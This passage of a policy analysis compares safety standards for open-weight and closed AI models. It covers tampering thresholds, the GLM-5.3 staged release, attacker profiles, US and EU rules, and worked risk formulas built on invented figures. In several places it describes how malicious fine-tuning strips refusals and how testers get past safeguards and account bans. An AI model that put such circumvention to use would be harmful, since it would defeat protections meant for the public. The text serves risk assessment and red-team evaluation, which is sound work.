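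For open weights, the yellow zone is therefore mostly a list of ways to avoid full publication, at least for a while. This is a problem for staged release, because a model that is tolerable only with identity checks doesn't become tolerable without them just because two months have passed. The developer should publish the weights only if the model has moved into the green zone, either because testers found less danger than they had feared or because defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The framework doesn't state this condition, and without it a developer could treat any delay as a safeguard.

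### Counting modification twice

The framework's central claim is that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed model. Tse and colleagues reason that conditions of use are looser once the weights are public and that more people can modify the model. They apply the lower threshold to the model's capability "as released", before anyone has tampered with it.

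The framework also tells developers to measure how much a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and calls such tests necessary before an open release. But it doesn't make clear which of the two measurements a developer should compare with the lower threshold, and the choice can determine whether a model passes.

Let c be the model's score as released, m the number of points that tampering adds, and T the threshold before any adjustment. A developer can allow for tampering by adding m to the score, so that the model passes if:

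c + m < T

Or it can leave the score alone and lower the threshold by m:

c < T − m

These are the same condition. If the developer does both, the model passes only if c + m < T − m, which means:

c < T − 2m

Suppose a model completes 30 out of 100 dangerous tasks as released and 45 after malicious fine-tuning, and the unadjusted threshold is 50.

| Score used | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
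| 30, as released | 50 | Passes, but the test ignores tampering |
| 30, as released | 35 | Passes |
| 45, after fine-tuning | 50 | Passes |
| 45, after fine-tuning | 35 | Fails, because the 15 points count twice |

Measuring the tampered model is better than lowering the threshold for the released one. Refusals hid gpt-oss's ability on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests but hardly affected the other three, so no single reduction in the threshold would have been right for all four. A lower threshold is at best a rough allowance for developers who lack the resources to run the attack.

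*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* has a similar problem. It would have regulators sort models into three access tiers, with the weights of models in the most capable tier never available to the public. If testers show that they can remove a model's safeguards, regulators may provisionally move the model up a tier. This counts the same weakness twice if the original tier was already based on tests run without safeguards.

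Even a single threshold can affect open-weight and closed models differently, because the framework lets developers assess a closed model as customers will get it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. The closed model benefits only if testing shows that these safeguards work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override safeguards on hosted models, and that the higher threshold for closed models assumes effective governance inside the company.

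### What a lower threshold can still cover

An open release may warrant a lower threshold even after testers have measured the worst that tampering can do, because more people can use the model for harm, nobody monitors them, and the developer can't take the model back.

A capability test shows what one attacker could do, but the harm also depends on how many people try. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly:

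N × p × (1 − s)

N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that each succeeds with the model's full help, and s is the share of attempts that the developer's safeguards stop. Suppose 20 people try through an API, p is 10%, and the safeguards stop 80% of attempts. The expected number of successes is 0.4. If the weights are public, s falls to zero, and N might rise to 40 because people no longer fear being caught. The expected number of successes is then 4. To bring it back to 0.4, the developer would have to release a model that gives each attacker only a 1% chance of success.

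None of this reduction is for tampering, because p already describes the model without its refusals. But the reduction can count the closed model's safeguards twice. If testers attacked that model with its filters and account bans running, its score already includes most of their effect. The standard should then lower the open threshold only for monitoring benefits that the test doesn't measure, such as noticing a new kind of misuse across many accounts or tracing an attack to a customer.

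Developers can't recall an open-weight model, which matters mostly because faulty tests can lead them to underestimate it. This justifies a larger margin for error, and the framework asks developers to report that their estimates of residual risk are less certain for open weights. A developer that has already added a margin for improvements people may make after release shouldn't also lower the threshold by the same margin.

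Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, and they suggest it could rise over time if outside researchers become good at finding threats in open models. They would test an open-weight model most intensively if it surpasses the best closed models, and more lightly if it is well below them. As with other comparisons with existing models, the checks could become lighter as rivals improve, even for a model that is dangerous in absolute terms.

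### Openness as a defence

The framework gives credit for openness through its societal resilience factor. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model to their own systems, keep it running during an emergency and share the tools they build. They also depend less on a few companies, whose filters may block their requests. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026).

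This is good evidence that unfiltered access can help a defender, but it doesn't show that everyone needs it. A closed developer could have given Hugging Face a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does for its security partners, although arranging that during an incident takes time. Attackers benefit from openness too. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

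Tse and colleagues acknowledge that openness lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than open-weight models gain dangerous abilities and reach attackers. They offer no way to measure either speed. Without one, a developer can easily overstate how much resilience reduces the risk, because its assessment includes the benefits it expects from its own release.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

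The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners used the model first in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Z.ai published the weights on August 28 after two more weeks of safety evaluation. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

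Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The company compared the model with its predecessor and two closed American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
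| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent", but Axios reports that the company had it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

The 30-point gain on ExploitBench suggests that a well-resourced attacker, as the framework defines one, might have trained GLM-5.2 to a similar level, since its weights were already public. Few groups have Z.ai's data and expertise, so this was probably beyond most criminals. But a test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed almost all of the gain, because the model seldom refused hacking tasks. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking had added very little, so the worst case depends heavily on who does the training.

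The framework recommends new tests whenever a developer changes its later training methods, even if the base model stays the same. GLM-5.3 illustrates why, but its model card reports only what the model could do as Z.ai ran it. The card includes no results from tampering tests, which the framework treats as necessary. Z.ai didn't break a rule it had already adopted, because the framework came out three months after the model card.

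Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia AI researcher who commented on drafts of the framework, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay set a useful precedent, but it was only three days longer than the interval Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3 and much shorter than the seven weeks needed to cover the slowest government assessment.

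Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start and has not said what finding would have extended it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

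A staged release would be more convincing if publication of the weights depended on results. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The company could have waited until the projects' maintainers had fixed, say, 90% of the most serious flaws before publishing the weights. This would have tied publication to an improvement in defence, though it would not have protected software that nobody had scanned.

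### Writing the attacker into the test plan

The framework's four types of attacker differ mainly in how well they can work with AI models and what resources they have. An "ordinary user" could be a teenager or an experienced virologist, and the two would need very different help from a model. James Zhang deals with this in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University that Zhang put online in August 2026. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels:

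- skill with AI, from writing prompts to changing weights and inventing new methods
- knowledge of the dangerous subject
- organisation, from a person alone to an institution with more than 100 members
- equipment and facilities
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

Zhang based the money levels partly on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, who has a seven-figure budget, would belong in the second-highest level, between $1 million and $10 million.

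Two of Zhang's examples show how a profile changes a test. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and can spend several months. Because the graduate already knows the science, testers should recruit people with similar training and find out whether the model helps them plan and solve practical problems. The other is a criminal gang of five with up to $1 million, good technical skills and less than a week. Testers should let a team work with the model over several sessions and find out whether it would speed up the gang's research on a target. The framework's types would not separate these cases clearly, and a quiz on virology or hacking would be a poor test of the graduate's case.

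Profiles also help settle details that testers might otherwise choose for convenience, such as whether to count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in 100. An attacker with a day and a small budget may get only five attempts. Zhang found that the safety policies of twelve developers seldom give enough detail to check such choices, because they use terms like "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Four of the twelve didn't describe an attacker. Magic, an American AI company, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million in computing power. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions.

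Developers still need to use the levels carefully. Zhang puts the microbiologist at the second level of AI skill, which means being able to run one's own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat apps. For an open-weight model, that difference may determine whether the person can use the download at all. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer has to choose a few and explain the choice. A profile also doesn't show how many such people exist, and anyone setting a standard needs to know that before lowering a threshold because more people can attack.

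Zhang describes each attacker separately, while Tse and colleagues point out that one attacker can pass an altered model to another. A good test plan would combine these ideas. Specialists with a large budget would first fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and increase its dangerous abilities. Testers would then give the altered model to people who match the microbiologist's profile, including the same budget and time, and compare their results with those of a similar group using existing tools.

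## The White House framework and the EU AI Act: which models must be tested

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3's weights. Governments that want a say in such decisions have to choose which models their rules cover. The White House's voluntary testing framework, finished in August 2026, reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act requires safety tests for the largest general-purpose models offered in the EU, including open-weight ones.

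### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed the executive order behind the American framework on June 2, 2026. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had planned to sign a broader version in May but disliked parts of it. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, after which the developer can share the model with "trusted partners" who protect critical infrastructure. Developers don't have to take part, and the order doesn't require them to get a licence or approval.

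The order is mainly about hacking. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

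A threshold based on hacking ability could apply equally to open and closed models. But the framework that officials showed companies on August 4 covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also said that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

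The review procedure suits closed models. Developers submit a version close to the one they plan to release, and it stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. For an open-weight model, these protections would end when the developer published the weights. The 30 days could still be valuable as the government's last chance to find a problem while the developer can act on it.

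The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it covered open models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, had asked Trump to release it in a coalition letter on September 9.

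Even the reported change might have little effect. If "frontier-level" means as capable as the best closed models, an open-weight model that stays a few months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes. Defining the term by a fixed score on the benchmark would avoid this problem.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models for years, and Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

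- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Mascellino mentions no exception for open releases. On that reading, it applies to Meta and Nvidia when they publish the weights of a frontier model, even though the August framework would not. But the accord is voluntary and doesn't set a test that a model must pass before release.

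On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies have until the end of December to hire external auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that standards for the internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January.

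The January standards will matter most for open-weight models. An auditor can check whether a closed model's filters and monitoring work while the company is running it, but there is little left to audit once a model's weights are public. An audit of an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, when the auditor can still check whether the company tested the model with its refusals removed and whether it would have withheld the weights after a bad result. If the January standards don't include such a test, Meta and Nvidia could comply fully while publishing a model whose worst-case abilities nobody has measured.

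### The case for leaving open models out

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Oktenli argues that a review of a closed model examines one product whose developer controls the safeguards and the servers, while an open-weight model soon has thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could therefore be obsolete within days, yet users might still take it as a sign of government approval.

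This is a good objection to testing only the original model as released. It is much weaker against a test like OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, which estimated what variants could do. If testers spend a million dollars trying to make a model dangerous and fail, their result is evidence about every variant that someone makes with less money and similar methods. That evidence will become less reliable as methods improve, but so will the test of a closed model. To avoid false reassurance, the government could publish the testers' budget and methods along with the result.

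Oktenli also worries that large companies can absorb the cost of months of legal work and testing while small American developers and research groups cannot, and that delays would help their Chinese competitors. A capability threshold deals with most of this, because few small developers can train a model that comes near it. It doesn't help a mid-sized company that has one very capable model but can't afford a seven-figure test. The government could run that test itself, as it already does with published models.

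Oktenli would rather test the systems that people run, including their tools, permissions and network access. The reasoning is that an agent with passwords and a live network connection can act, while a model in a repository only has the potential to. This is a sensible way to protect a bank that builds an agent on an open-weight model, but it doesn't protect against a criminal who builds one, because the criminal won't submit it for review.

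Exclusion may not help open developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people expect exclusion to spare these developers regulatory obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. A voluntary programme could easily let them, so those that wanted a government test would no longer be at a disadvantage.

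### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 prompted the letter because the Chinese model came close to American ones at a much lower price and the administration was considering action against such models.

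Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open-weight models to open-source software, which large technology companies, the military and federal agencies rely on. It argues that American leadership depends on AI spreading into every part of the economy, which one excellent model can't achieve alone. Open weights have real benefits, since they let more companies compete and give customers more control over what they use.

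The letter also claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes both claims in a statement published by Anthropic. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a defence could take years. The evidence on hacking is more mixed, and Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 is one case where an open-weight model helped defenders.

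Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei says the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are "a public good". He would instead require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt less capable ones from startups and universities. He says that whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

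Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from rules that make open releases harder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a danger of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's proposal partly answers that criticism by putting Anthropic's own models through the same tests, but how well it does so depends on details the statement doesn't give. If "the same tests" included malicious fine-tuning for open models and only a list of known jailbreaks for closed ones, Anthropic's competitors would bear most of the burden.

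The letter and Amodei's proposal are also less opposed than the argument about signatures suggests, because a company can oppose a ban on open-weight models and still accept tests for the few most capable ones. The disagreement would come when a model failed. A mandatory test has little effect unless failure can stop the release, and stopping the release would restrict that model.

### Chinese models

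Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme was unlikely to attract their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Others worry that the hands-off treatment of open models will give Chinese companies an advantage. The administration has considered separate measures against those companies, including trade restrictions and rules for American companies that host their models.

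Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes the same standard for models from any country, whether open-weight or closed. CAISI would test models quickly and publish the results. Its parent agency would then write voluntary guidelines, which cloud providers and large customers would adopt to reassure their own clients. Government contracts could later make the guidelines binding, as they did with a security guideline for defence contractors. The article estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for CAISI to test models regularly.

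This would put pressure on Chinese developers without needing their consent, since many businesses use their models through American cloud companies, but it would not stop anyone from downloading the weights. The proposed standard would test for jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, and also for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A model's ideological alignment may matter to a government customer, but it shows little about whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

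In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) expects open-weight models to need different safety rules from closed ones. Hedlin argues that an agreement with China would be easier if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would then give up something similar. Without a leading open-weight model, the US might seem to be using safety as an excuse to hold back Chinese companies.

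### When the EU Act applies to open models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count, and the Commission can add a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or number of users.

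Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market, and the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026, mainly postpones the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

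The Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. Developers who qualify don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply when a model poses systemic risk, so the same testing requirements apply to a very large open-weight model as to a closed one.

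The Commission's 2025 guidelines require more than published weights for the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and it can't demand a separate agreement for some commercial uses. The developer also can't charge for the model. Just Security reports that under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Kimi K3 therefore probably wouldn't count as open-source, even if it were small enough for the exemption to matter.

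The size threshold can miss capable models. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so even at full speed the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would be about 3 × 10^24. The model therefore seems to fall below the threshold, and the Act would not have required the worst-case tests OpenAI ran. The results of those tests were reassuring, but another developer could train a model of the same size on more dangerous material and skip the tests.

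The American order would avoid this mistake by measuring hacking ability directly, but the August framework excludes the model because of how it is distributed. A rule that combined the American kind of threshold with the EU's coverage would leave fewer gaps than either does now.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act has little detail on how to test models. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people.

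The Code doesn't set separate thresholds for open and closed models. Under the Code, companies decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They also consider sources of that risk, including the form of release and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Testers have to try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's scenario realistically would. For a downloadable model, that should include fine-tuning, since those attackers can do it.

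The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. It says companies should take their release strategy into account, which is a good way to match the attackers they consider to the access each release gives. Read literally, the Code doesn't require tamper-resistant safeguards for every open release, since a company could instead show that the model poses an acceptable risk without them. One safeguard the Code suggests is giving vetted users access before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

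The chapter also applies a form of marginal-risk argument by exempting a model from the Code's security requirements if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since few criminals would steal a model when they can download a better one. But it also means a strong open release anywhere in the world can lower the protection the Code requires for weaker closed models.

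Timing is the Code's main weakness for open releases. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, and in some cases can send the full version up to 15 working days later. The Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would come too late for weights people have already downloaded.

The American framework gives officials up to 30 days before release, but reportedly only for closed models, which are easier to correct after release than open-weight ones. The EU AI Act covers large open-weight models but has no waiting period.

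The Code's effect also depends on who signs it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. If a foreign developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, then under the guidelines, whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as its provider. That company may lack the money and expertise to test a leading model.

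### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider under the Act, with legal duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the modifier doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the changes, such as documenting the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on the much heavier duties that apply to such models.

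The rule spares the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach a third. To see how few, suppose a company spends $1 million on further training and pays $2 for each hour on an H100 chip. It gets 500,000 hours, or 1.8 × 10^9 seconds. At 40% of full speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the total is:

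1.8 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a third is 10^25. The company has used about 7% of the amount that would make it a provider. At the same prices, the rule has these effects on models of different sizes:

| Operations used to train the original | One third | Cost of reaching one third | Does a $1 million modification count? |
|---|---|---|---|
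| 2 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | $0.9 million | Yes |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | $14 million | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | $139 million | No |

The larger the original model, the more someone can change it without becoming responsible for the result. Spending a million dollars on further training would make someone responsible for their version of the smallest model in the table, but with only light duties, because that model falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Spending the same amount on any of the larger models would not make them responsible, although a dangerous version of one of those could do more harm.

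Most of the attacks in earlier experiments would use a tiny fraction of the limit. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.06% as much compute as the original training. It would have to be about 600 times as long to reach the one-third limit. Removing refusals takes much less compute, since 64 harmful examples were enough for one attack in TamperBench.

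Criminals would ignore the threshold wherever the EU set it, so it matters mainly for people who modify models openly. Suppose the biology start-up in METR's example took a model large enough to pose systemic risk, spent $1 million on retraining it and published the new weights. The start-up would not count as a provider under the one-third test, so it would not have to find out whether its version could help someone make a weapon. The original developer's tests might not cover that version either, if the developer assumed that anyone modifying the model would spend less or use different data.

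Later training can greatly increase a model's hacking ability, as it did for GLM-5.3. The guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of developing the same model, so the developer of a systemic-risk model must keep the model's assessment up to date. An outside company that made the same improvement would have no such duty if it used less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

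The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so the Commission can treat a smaller modification as significant. It could also designate a dangerous modified model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model among the thousands that people upload. Lowering the fraction to 0.05% would cover the *Deep Ignorance* attack, but it would also cover many harmless projects and still miss the removal of refusals.

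Responsibility could instead depend on what the original developer tested. The developer would publish the limits of its worst-case test, such as up to $1 million of further training on biology and hacking data. Anyone who stayed within those limits could rely on the result, but anyone who went beyond them, or used a kind of data the test had left out, would have to repeat the relevant tests before publishing the new weights. A company that taught a model to draft contracts would not need to run any tests, while the biology start-up might have to run a few weeks of them. This would also give developers a reason to test more widely, because customers would prefer a model they could adapt without retesting.

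## One standard applied to two forms of release: a worked example

One way to decide whether a release is safe enough, whether the model is open-weight or closed, is to set a single limit on residual risk and let developers use different evidence to show they meet it. The developer of a closed model can show that its safeguards hold, while the developer of an open-weight model has to show that the model would do little harm without safeguards.

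### Safety cases

Developers can present this evidence in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that safeguards keep the risk tolerable. Once the weights are public, a developer can rarely make a control case.

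The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives five steps for judging safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the retest plan are sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it. The result is a reasoned judgment, not an estimate of risk, and the guidance does not cover security against model theft.

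*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn the evidence into a number. It considers a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts write requests that this attacker would need to make. Paid testers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. When the system would normally ban a tester, the developer instead adds to that tester's total time, based on how long a second team needs to get a new account.

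The developer then estimates how many attackers the delay would stop. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model reaches a 10% chance of success after 20 days, and getting the same answers past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. If four in five novices would keep going for 20 days but only one in five for 60, the safeguards stop three quarters of the novices who would otherwise have reached a 10% chance. To estimate the risk the model adds, the developer multiplies the average chance of success by the yearly number of attempts and the damage from each success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

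Testing continues after release. If the risk estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that requires only a few answers from the model. Clymer and colleagues exclude open-weight models, for which this post-release step would not work.

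### The formula

A similar calculation can cover both forms of release. The expected harm from a model is:

T × the sum, over all types of attacker, of (N × b × u × H)

- N is the number of attempts a year.
- b is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards within their budget.
- u is the added chance of success once they have the model's full help.
- H is the harm from one successful attack.
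- T is the number of years the model stays available and attackers still want to use it.

A closed model has a second term for theft:

q × S × the sum of (N × u × H)

Here q is the chance that someone steals the weights, and S is how long attackers would use the stolen copy. The term omits b because the thief can remove or bypass every safeguard. It assumes that the thief publishes the weights. It also slightly overestimates the risk because it counts some attackers twice, as they might have succeeded through the API anyway.

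The standard should measure the added chance of success from a fixed baseline, so that a rival's release can't lower it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks. For each of ten kinds of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. It then multiplies the total by a factor for the form of release: 1 for a public API, 2 for open weights, and 0.001 to 0.09 for an API limited to vetted customers, depending on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of damage a year. Safeguards would have to cut that to about 1.5% of the estimate to keep it below $1 billion. They stress that the release factors are their own guesses. Keeping b and T separate makes it clearer which parts of such a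 factor a developer could test.

### Three versions of one model

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model can help people attack company networks, and the standard limits the added damage to $20 million over the model's useful life, which is two years for both forms of release. After that, attackers will have moved on to better models.

The dangerous version of the model gives attackers this much help when nothing restricts it:

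| Attacker | Attempts a year (N) | Added chance of success (u) | Damage per success (H) | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1% | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| Skilled criminals | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Professional teams | 10 | 10% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | | | | $31 million |

The chance of getting past the safeguards (b) depends on how people reach the model:

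| Attacker | Download | API with poor safeguards | API with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Skilled criminals | 100% | 90% | 5% |
| Professional teams | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The figure for novices is 100% for the download because they can use a copy that someone else has altered. For the API, there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights, and attackers would use the stolen copy for an average of one year.

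The weak version gives each type of attacker a tenth of the added chance of success, so it would add $3.1 million a year without any safeguards. As a download, it adds:

2 × $3.1 million = $6.2 million

Through the API with poor safeguards, the yearly damage is $0.09 million from novices, $0.9 million from skilled criminals and $2 million from professional teams, or $2.99 million altogether. With theft, the total is:

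2 × $2.99 million + 0.05 × 1 × $3.1 million ≈ $6.1 million

Both releases pass. The developer can make an inability case for either one and doesn't need to prove that any safeguard works.

The dangerous version fails as a download:

2 × $31 million = $62 million

With poor safeguards, the API does hardly any better. Novices add $0.9 million a year, skilled criminals $9 million and professional teams $20 million, for a total of $29.9 million:

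2 × $29.9 million + 0.05 × 1 × $31 million ≈ $61.4 million

With strong safeguards, the yearly damage falls to $0.01 million from novices, $0.5 million from skilled criminals and $4 million from professional teams, or $4.51 million altogether:

2 × $4.51 million + 0.05 × 1 × $31 million ≈ $10.6 million

The API now passes, but the download still adds $62 million and fails.

| Version | API | Download |
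|---|---|---|
| Weak model, poor API safeguards | $6.1 million, passes | $6.2 million, passes |
| Dangerous model, poor API safeguards | $61.4 million, fails | $62 million, fails |
| Dangerous model, strong API safeguards | $10.6 million, passes | $62 million, fails |

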